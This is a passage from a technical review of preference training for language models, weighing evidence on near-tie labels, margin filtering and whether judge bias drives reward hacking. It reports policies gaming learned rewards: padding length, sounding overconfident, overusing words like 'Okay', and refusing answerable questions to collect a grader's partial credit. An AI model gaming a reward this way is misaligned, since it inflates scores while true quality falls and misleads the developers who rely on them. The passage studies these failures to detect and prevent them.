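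The two findings are compatible. Scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 6 have a variance of 1.04 and still include pairs that are 2 or 3 points apart. But if two of five scores are 4 points apart, the variance is at least 1.6, even when the other three are halfway between them. The limit on variance therefore excludes the wide pairs that did worst in the margin test and keeps the moderate ones. It may also do more than this, because adding it after all the other rules raised the average from 44.61 to 45.68.

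The variance rule would mean something different late in training. In *AIR*, low-variance prompts are those that models of very different ability answer about equally well. When all the responses come from one late-stage policy, scores may vary little on nearly every prompt, and the lowest-variance prompts will be those with the most ties.

### The Direct Nash Optimization sweep

Direct Nash Optimization treats preference training as a game between two policies and looks for a policy that no other beats more than half of the time. Its practical version is iterative DPO on pairs that the judge scores far apart. The exact loss, like cDPO, gives some weight to each ordering of a pair. The practical version drops the less likely ordering, which leaves the DPO loss, and the wide margin is meant to justify this.

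Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum score margin from 1 to 5, with GPT-4o scoring responses from 0 to 6. The win rates below are length-adjusted and measured against GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a win rate of 31.7% before this training.

| Minimum margin | Pairs | Win rate | Winners written by GPT-4o | Average score of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% | 30% | 3.7 |
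| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% | 38% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% | 38% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% | 35% | 0.9 |

The differences are too small to rank the thresholds. Each row is a single run, and the standard error of an ordinary win rate in these evaluations is up to 1.9 points. A run with the same minimum margin of 2 in another version of the pipeline reached 43.9%, so implementation details could matter more than the choice of margin within the range tested.

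The smallest dataset in the sweep, with 1,815 wide-margin pairs, did as well as the one with 148,764 pairs. With one pass in batches of 32, that is about 57 updates against 4,600, not counting pairs carried over from earlier rounds. This may not mean that one wide pair is as useful as dozens of close ones, because the number of pairs seems to have made little difference in this setting. In the paper's test of sample counts, going from 6,733 to 68,819 pairs barely moved the win rate, and the average scores of the chosen and rejected responses hardly changed either. If a few thousand pairs already give most of the improvement, we can't conclude from the sweep that the wide margin made the smallest dataset effective.

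The sweep is also weak evidence about training on close pairs alone, because each threshold keeps all the wider pairs. Roughly 60% of the pairs in the first row were probably only 1 point apart, and including them lowered performance by at most 2.4 points. No run included exact ties or used all the pairs without a filter. Tsai and colleagues report that the method's original developers compared filtered with unfiltered data and found that filtering helped.

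GPT-4o wrote some of the winning responses and also judged the final test. The share of winners it wrote doesn't closely follow the win rate, but it is one more reason not to attribute the small rise at a margin of 3 to the margin itself.

### Image pairs from the same four samples

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a better-designed test on image generation in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*. They generated four images for each prompt and scored them with a reward model called ImageReward. They then trained with a version of DPO on the pair with the largest margin, the pair with the smallest, or all six pairs. The largest-margin and smallest-margin datasets have the same prompts, source and number of pairs.

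The model trained on the largest-margin pairs learned fastest and had the best final result. The model trained on the smallest-margin pairs improved slowly, and the one trained on all the pairs came in between. Chen and colleagues write that low-margin pairs degrade performance, but the model trained only on those pairs still improved. They also assume that ImageReward's scores match human preferences, so their experiment shows that a model can learn slowly from close pairs even when the labels are assumed to be correct. It doesn't measure the harm from wrong labels.

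The design would work equally well for text, but the effect may differ in size. These image generators remove noise from a picture step by step, and their version of DPO compares noise-prediction errors rather than word probabilities. Four images made from different random noise may also vary more than four answers from a language model late in training.

The proposed remedy exaggerates small differences between near-tied images. It keeps all the images and weights each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, the weights are 1.7, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6, so training favours the one good image and treats the other three almost alike. With scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the weights are 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns differences of 0.01 into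 strong preferences. The method skips a group only if all its scores are identical.

### Text experiments with equal numbers of pairs

The pairing experiment by Xiao and colleagues is the closest match among text experiments, because every dataset had one pair per prompt and all the responses came from the policy. Training on pairs of two high-scoring responses worked much worse than training on moderately separated pairs. But the responses in the high-scoring pairs were still about a standard deviation apart, so they were not necessarily near ties.

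The equal-sized selections by Qi and colleagues seem to support the other side, since pairs with a small DPO margin beat random pairs. Huang and colleagues show how both results can hold. They rank pairs by

$$M_{AP}=|\text{reward-model margin}|-|\text{policy margin}|$$

At the optimum of the DPO objective, the reward margin and the policy margin are equal, so the difference between them estimates how much the policy still has to learn from a pair. Selecting for a large difference favours pairs that are far apart in judged quality but that the policy doesn't yet distinguish. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the top 40% of pairs under several measures, and this difference gave better results than a wide reward margin alone, a small policy margin alone or random selection.

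In this dispute, "close" can mean a small judge margin or a small policy margin, and the best pairs in this test had a wide judge margin and a small policy margin. The measure does not favour near ties in true quality. In iterative DPO, it reduces to the judge margin at the start of each round, when every policy margin is zero.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 recheck the reward model's labels on the top 10% of pairs under their measure and the top 10% under a version without the absolute values. That version favours pairs whose label the policy strongly contradicts. GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often on the pairs chosen by the original measure. This fits the suspicion that many strongly contradicted labels are wrong, though GPT-4 and the policy could also share a bias.

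### Which claims survive

When the number of pairs is equal, the best-supported claim is that models learn less from close pairs than from moderately separated ones. The difference was clear in the text experiment by Xiao and colleagues and in the image experiment, and *AIR* found a small difference in the same direction. There is much less support for the stronger claim that close pairs harm models. In both experiments with a clear difference, models trained only on the closer pairs still improved.

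Wider margins are not always better for text. *AIR* found the widest pairs worst, Xiao and colleagues got poor results from the lowest-scoring responses, and results in the Direct Nash Optimization sweep barely changed with the margin. The information argument for close pairs supports only choosing pairs with clear differences that the policy has yet to learn.

None of these tests used pairs that a stronger judge had confirmed as near ties, so they can't show whether poor results on close pairs come from wrong labels or from responses too similar for even a correct label to help much.

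### A comparison that would decide the matter

A developer could separate these explanations with samples from a single late-stage policy. For each of, say, 10,000 prompts, the policy would write 16 responses and the usual judge would score them. One high-scoring response would go into two pairs, one with a response that scored almost the same and one with a response that scored moderately lower. The rejected responses should have similar lengths. The developer would then train copies of the policy on four datasets of 10,000 pairs each, with the same number of updates:

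1. the moderately separated pairs, with the usual judge's labels
2. the close pairs, with the usual judge's labels
3. the same close pairs, with labels from a stronger judge or an answer key
4. the same close pairs, with random labels

If the stronger judge's labels raise the results on close pairs to the level of the separated pairs, wrong labels were the main problem. If those labels hardly improve the results, the close pairs probably contain little useful training signal, provided that the stronger judge is accurate on them. Comparing the usual judge's labels with random ones shows whether its labels are useful on close pairs. If its labels do worse than random ones, they are probably biased, because random errors alone would not make them worse than chance.

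The stronger judge should also be able to declare a tie. Its ties would show how many of the close pairs are near ties. In the remaining pairs, the cases where it reverses the usual judge's choice would show how often that judge picked the wrong winner. People should check a sample of both the ties and the reversals, in case the two judges share a preference for length or style.

Two further datasets would test whether a developer should delete close pairs. One would add 10,000 close pairs to the original 10,000 separated pairs, and the other would add 10,000 more separated pairs from the same prompts. Comparing each with the original set alone would show whether close pairs do harm, add nothing, or help less than more separated pairs would.

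Each dataset needs several training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, five runs per dataset give a standard error of about 0.9 points on the difference between two averages. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of 3 points, but not the 1.29 points that separated the close and moderate pairs in *AIR*. The final test should use people, an answer key or a judge that supplied none of the labels.

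## Do noisy late-stage labels cause reward hacking?

If near ties only slowed training down, a developer could put up with them. Reward hacking would be worse, because the policy's score would keep rising while its true quality stalled or fell. There are three different answers to whether unreliable labels on near ties cause it:

- Random errors cancel out, so they slow learning but don't teach the policy anything false.
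- Errors that lean one way add up over thousands of near ties, until the policy has learned the judge's bias as if it were quality.
- Any imperfect score leads to hacking if a policy optimizes it for long enough, whether or not the labels were noisy.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but each has a different remedy. More data helps against random errors, while dropping or rebalancing near ties helps against errors in one direction. If every imperfect score gets hacked, cleaning up the near ties will only delay the problem, so the developer also has to limit the optimization or keep correcting the score.

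### Random errors that a reward model stores

Random label errors cancel out only on average, so a reward model trained on a limited number of labels will overrate some responses. Its scores stay fixed while the policy trains on them, so the policy can learn to produce the kinds of responses the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward model is accurate except that it rates one bad response in every 1,000 above all the others. If a developer samples 10 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, they keep a bad one 1% of the time. With 1,000 samples this happens 63% of the time, and with 12,500 it nearly always happens. As the number of samples grows, the true quality of the chosen response rises at first, because larger samples include better responses, and then falls as bad ones are chosen more often. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization.

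In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) looked for reward hacking when 25% of the labels were wrong, a rate they chose to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the measure of true quality and had it label pairs of responses from a small policy. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, either clean or with 25% of them wrong. They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses or to train the policy by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the large model.

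Overoptimization also occurred with clean labels, so it doesn't require label noise, but noise made it harder to prevent. Coste and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models trained on the same data from different random starts. Picking the best response by this average prevented overoptimization with clean labels but not with noisy ones. One model that badly overrates a response can still distort the average, since a score 10 points too high raises it by 2. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, prevented overoptimization with both clean and noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small penalty for diverging from the initial policy.

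The five models disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy, and their disagreement grew about 2.5-fold as the policy trained on their average score. This suggests the policy was moving towards responses that at least one model overrated.

The experiment is good evidence that random errors can contribute to hacking, but those errors fell on all kinds of pairs, not just near ties. A wrong label on a near tie only swaps two responses that deserve almost the same score, so it should produce smaller mistakes than a wrong label on a clear pair, which teaches the reward model that a bad response beats a good one. The main tests also used reward models with just 44 million parameters and trained them on the same data five times, which gave them plenty of opportunity to memorize wrong labels.

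DPO is less exposed to reward hacking from noisy labels because it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Each new round brings new responses and new random errors. The policy can still learn to exploit a systematic error, which the judge makes every time it sees a certain kind of response.

### How a small lean adds up

If a judge picks the longer response in 60% of 10,000 near ties, longer responses are preferred 2,000 more times than shorter ones, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 100. *PRIMEAPE* found a rate of 68.7% on pairs that people had declared ties, and at that rate the difference would be about 3,700.

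A small bias in the judge is hard to notice in a small sample. Among 100 near ties, a 60% preference for one kind of response gives that kind 20 more labels than the other, and chance produces a difference of about 10. A developer who checks 100 labels by hand could easily conclude that the judge is fair. At 10,000 pairs, even a 51% preference produces a difference of 200, twice the chance variation.

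How strongly the policy learns to favour longer responses depends on the share of near ties in the data, even if the judge's bias stays the same. Suppose length is unrelated to quality in the clear pairs, so the longer response wins half of them. If a fifth of all pairs are near ties, the longer response wins 52% of the labels overall, and a policy that learned only about length would settle at a margin of 0.08 in its favour. If four fifths are near ties, the longer response wins 58% and the margin is 0.32. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the policy's odds of giving the longer response instead of the shorter one rise 2.2-fold in the first case and 25-fold in the second.

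Repeated rounds of training remove the limit on this process. In a single round, a 60% preference for longer responses stops raising the margin at 0.41. But if the next round uses the updated policy as its reference, the margin restarts at zero and the same judge can raise it by another 0.41. One pass over the data may not raise the margin that far, but no round's labels indicate whether earlier rounds have already made the responses long enough.

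The process ends when extra length does enough harm. If a judge adds half a point for every 100 tokens, it favours the longer of two samples until another 100 tokens lowers true quality by half a point. Padding can therefore be harmless in the first round, when the bias only decides between equally good responses, but in later rounds the same bias can lead the policy to prefer worse ones.

### Errors about one answer and errors about a kind of answer

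This arithmetic assumes that the policy applies what it learns from one pair to others. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* tests when that happens. In 814 reinforcement-learning runs, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". A grader gave 1 point for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for "I don't know". The runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 new ones.

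The graders included an answer key, several AI judges and artificial graders that the experimenters designed to make particular mistakes. One artificial grader accepted 35% of all wrong answers, chosen by a fixed rule unrelated to their content. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35 to 36% of those to new questions, which is no better than chance. The policies had memorized individual wrong answers that the grader accepted, and this didn't help them on new questions.

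Errors about a whole category had a very different effect. The training questions included twelve capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that the Llama model answered correctly before training. The experimenters changed only the grader's verdict on those twelve answers, then asked the trained model for capitals of other former states that it had also known before training. The model refused 5% of these new questions when the grader had accepted all twelve answers (0, 1 and 13% in three runs) and 90% when the grader had rejected them all (79, 93 and 100% in three runs).

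Under a stricter grader, Llama refused 31% of the new former-state questions when the grader rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, 91% when it rejected eight and 97% when it rejected all of them. In all these tests, Llama still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

Real judges caused the same loss. At its strictest setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B rejected eleven of the twelve answers, and Llama then refused 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it could previously answer. It could still produce most of the answers, because it gave the right capital for 94% of the refused questions when the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know". This fits the definition of reward hacking, because refusing earned half a point from a judge that would often have given nothing for a correct answer. On questions from the same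 dataset, an accurate grader would have scored Llama 80.7 out of 100 before training and 69.0 after.

The next table compares how far different errors spread from the training questions to new ones. A value of 1 would mean that an error changed the policy's behaviour equally on both.

| Grader's error | Effect on new questions relative to training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
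| Accepts wrong answers that other judges would reject | 0.09 |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. This is the most relevant result for near ties, because the policy can detect length in any answer. A judge that favours length in near ties makes the same kind of error, whereas the errors from a coin toss are arbitrary.

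A policy can also exaggerate its judge's bias. Llama refused 62 to 95% of the former-state capitals that the strict judges would have accepted, but it still answered nearly all the questions about present-day capitals, including many whose answers its judge would have rejected. The judges were only less confident about former states, but the policy learned a general rule of refusing questions about them. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they shared the same bias. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers and led the two policies to refuse 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew.

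Errors spread evenly across question types also did harm. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37 to 39% of correct answers because it accepted only certain wordings. Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions and did slightly worse than before training, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the policy replying "I don't know" to everything. Every wrongly rejected answer made "I don't know" look better than answering, even though the errors favoured no topic. Whether errors cancel therefore depends on the choice the policy is learning to make, which here was whether to answer or say "I don't know".

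The experiment rewarded single answers directly instead of using preference pairs, and its questions had correct answers of a few words, so it didn't test open-ended responses or near ties. A DPO policy would learn from a comparison between two responses, so the effect of an opinion about the topic would cancel if it applied equally to both, while the effects of traits that differ between them, such as length or tone, would remain.

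### When training enlarges small differences

A judge's bias on near ties may change its scores by only a few hundredths of a point. In GRPO this can be enough, because many versions standardize the scores within each group, much as Chen, Lin and colleagues did with their groups of four images:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of sample $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly training reinforces the sample.

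Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this division for reward hacking in image generation. Images made from the same prompt often get almost the same score, and the division exaggerates trivial differences between them, creating what they call an "illusory advantage". In their experiments, training with one reward model produced oversaturated images and training with another produced unnaturally dark ones, even as the scores kept rising.

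The average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose scores are not all identical, because $r_i-\mu$ shrinks along with $\sigma$. The training step therefore doesn't grow without limit as the scores converge, although the paper's description of it as proportional to $1/\sigma$ could suggest that it does. But the step also doesn't shrink when the images are nearly tied, so a group without meaningful differences influences training as much as a group with large ones.

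In a group of two samples whose scores differ by $g$, each score is $g/2$ from the mean and the standard deviation is also $g/2$, so dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 whatever the value of $g$. DPO's hard labels also keep only which response won, so at the start of a round a judge margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5. Soft labels and margin filtering avoid this as long as the judge's margin is a fair guide to the quality gap.

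*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with win rates. A judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that comparing two close images is more reliable than scoring each one accurately. On their own benchmark, which measures how well images match prompts, the untrained model scored 61.3, the two models trained on scores reached 58.8 and 63.6, and the one trained on win rates reached 69.5.

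Win rates don't remove the exaggeration, though. If a judge ranks eight nearly identical images consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1, as they would for eight very different images. The method helps only if the comparisons are less biased than the scores. The experiment can't show whether they are, because the comparisons came from a reward model that reasons before it decides, while the scores came from other models. A better judge could account for much of the gain.

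*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores but reduces the influence of doubtful ones. It scores each response in two ways and gives the response less weight when the training score is well above the other score. It applies these weights before calculating the group average, because a single inflated score raises the average and makes the other responses look worse than they are. If all the scores in a group are doubtful, it also scales down the update for the whole group, since lowering every weight equally would otherwise change nothing. In a test on medical reasoning, the score from an independent judge was 0.317 with this method and 0.271 without it, and the training score exceeded the judge's score by a smaller margin.

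Dividing by the standard deviation can't be the whole cause of hacking. In a later experiment, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues left this step out of GRPO and still found extensive hacking (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026).

### Length over successive rounds

Growing response length is the easiest form of reward hacking to track over several rounds. In the four-round experiment in *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, ordinary self-rewarding made responses 42% longer. Longer responses can be better, so the increase alone doesn't prove hacking. The evidence would be stronger if the policy's win rate rose with length while tests less sensitive to length showed little or no gain.

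In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed both real progress and hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds of DPO. The first round used ready-made responses. In the later rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt and a reward model chose the better one. By the third round, the policy's answers were about four times as long as the starting model's. According to the paper, such answers contain meaningless repetition.

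| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

Between the first and third rounds of ordinary DPO, the raw win rate rose by 27 points and the length-adjusted win rate by 16, while the Arena-Hard score fell by 4. The policy probably improved at some things, but the raw win rate greatly overstates its progress.

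The remedy adds the difference in length to the policy margin:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02 and measured length in tokens. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the loss treats the pair as if it already had a margin of 2, so its starting weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. The policy therefore learns less from pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

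The right size for the penalty depends on the judge. If a judge picks the longer response in 60% of near ties, the policy settles at a margin of $0.41-0.02\,\Delta$ in favour of the longer response, where $\Delta$ is the difference in tokens. The penalty cancels the bias when the responses differ by about 20 tokens. At a difference of 100 tokens, the policy favours the shorter response by a margin of 1.6. The penalty also applies to clear pairs, where it lowers the margin for longer responses that are better.

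*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses a more targeted rule for near ties. If several responses score close to the top, the procedure picks the shortest as the chosen one. Suppose the scores are 4.6, 4.5 and 3.0, and the longest response has the 4.6. If the cut-off for "close" is 0.2, the procedure chooses the response with 4.5. The rule uses length only when the judge's scores barely distinguish the responses' quality. If the cut-off is too large, the rule starts to reject responses that are better because they are more complete.

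None of this proves that near ties caused the growth in length. In the three-round experiment, the reward model could also have scored longer responses higher on clear pairs, and the experimenters did not sort the pairs by quality gap. The length penalty applied to all pairs, so its success doesn't show which ones caused the growth.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

After a developer corrects a judge for length, it must still pick a winner in every near tie, and its other biases can decide which response wins. Suppose a judge adds 1 point for the longer response and 0.4 for the more confident one, and the longer of two equally good responses is also the more cautious. The longer response wins 65% of the time. If the developer removes the length bonus, the shorter, more confident response wins 60% of the time, so the policy learns to sound confident instead of learning to be wordy.

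In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this kind of exchange in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a strong reward model's scores, with no length penalty or one of two penalties, and did four runs per setting. The table compares no penalty with the larger penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Larger length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
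| Average confidence that the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the policy's tendency to give in when a user disagreed both stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage.

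Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to pressure shifting from one bias to another. A length penalty discourages the policy from expressing doubt, which takes extra words, and reward models tend to favor confident answers. This explains the rise in confidence well, but it explains the fall in accuracy less well, because shorter answers may also leave the policy less room to work out the facts. Either way, the penalty would have looked successful in a test that measured only length.

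They also prove that a fixed set of test responses can't reveal this problem, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. Their proof applies the same correction to a single reward model with four different reference models, and the fixed test gives identical results in all four cases. But after training, one policy is better, one is better but has gained another bias, one has exchanged one bias for another without improving, and one is worse because the correction went too far. To tell these apart, a developer has to look at responses from the trained policies. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

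They also applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across the pooled responses to all the AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. The two responses in a preference pair always share a prompt, so the bias within prompts is the one that affects near ties.

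### Hacking with human labels

The results in *Reward Bias Substitution* concern a reward model's biases, whatever their origin. Baldo and colleagues show how severe reward hacking can be with reward models trained on human preferences. One of their reward models was based on clinical psychologists' judgments and the other on readers' preferences between short stories. Each was the only reward in 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

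Both scores kept rising while results on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. The counselling policy dropped from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end of training, and the writing policy dropped from 58.9 to 54.8. Each policy also came to overuse one word. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

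Near ties can do damage even if every verdict is acceptable. If two replies are otherwise equal but only one begins with "Okay", a reader might reasonably pick either. The harm comes when too many replies begin that way, which a judge that sees one pair at a time can't detect.

The remedy in this experiment was to keep updating the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of responses and looked for habits that the reward model seemed to reward. A second model then deducted half a point for each listed habit it found in a response. The final benchmark scores were 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing, both higher than training on the reward model alone had reached at any stage. Retraining the counselling reward model on the habits the procedure had uncovered did not prevent hacking.

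These runs support the view that long optimization exploits flaws in any learned score. Near ties may still have played a role, because the human preference data must have contained some and the experimenters didn't trace the habits to particular labels. Coste and colleagues' runs with clean labels are stronger evidence that hacking can occur without label errors. Every label in those runs agreed with the model that defined true quality, and the policy still ended up producing responses that the smaller reward models overrated.

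### Comparing the judge's labels with coin flips

The experiments above don't show how much of the hacking comes from the judge's labels on near ties. None of them includes a direct test, which would train three policies on the same pairs, one with the judge's labels on the near ties, one with coin flips in place of those labels, and one with the near ties removed.

The closest evidence is a comparison of two artificial graders in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. One rejected the same correct training answers as a real judge, and the other rejected the same number of answers, chosen by an arbitrary rule. The Qwen policy refused to name 77% of the former-state capitals it had known when trained with the judge's pattern, and 32% with the arbitrary one. Llama refused about 95% in both cases, but it refused only 5% of present-day capitals with the judge's pattern and 60% with the arbitrary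 one. The judge's errors therefore caused a targeted loss, while the arbitrary errors made Llama refuse both kinds of question. However, this test reversed verdicts on correct answers, whereas a random label on a near tie chooses between two responses of nearly equal value.

For preference pairs, a developer could adapt the earlier proposal for comparing close and separated pairs, which already includes random labels and a stronger judge to identify the near ties. To test for hacking, each version of the training data would contain the same clear pairs and differ only in its treatment of the near ties. The developer would repeat that treatment over several rounds, because one round may be too short for a bias to build up. The three answers predict different results:

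| Treatment of near ties | If random errors only slow learning | If one-directional errors add up | If any imperfect score gets hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's labels | No hacking | Hacking that grows with each round | Hacking |
| Coin flips | Same result as the judge's labels | Little hacking | Hacking |
| Near ties removed | No hacking, and the most progress per update | Little hacking | Hacking |

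The comparison between the judge's labels and coin flips is the most informative, because both policies train on the same pairs for the same number of updates. If the responses in each pair are equally good, neither set of labels contains information about quality, so any lasting difference between the policies must come from the judge's preferences. A further version could reverse all the judge's verdicts on near ties. If the policy is learning the judge's preference for length from those verdicts, reversing them should make responses shorter, or at least slow their growth.

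The developer would have to track the judge's score, people's preferences in blind comparisons, and traits such as length, stated confidence, formatting and repeated phrases. If the judge's score rose but people's preferences did not improve, that would indicate hacking, and changes in the traits would show what the policy had learned to exploit. The clear pairs should have labels from people or an answer key. Otherwise, all the policies could learn the judge's bias from those pairs, which could hide the effect of the near ties.
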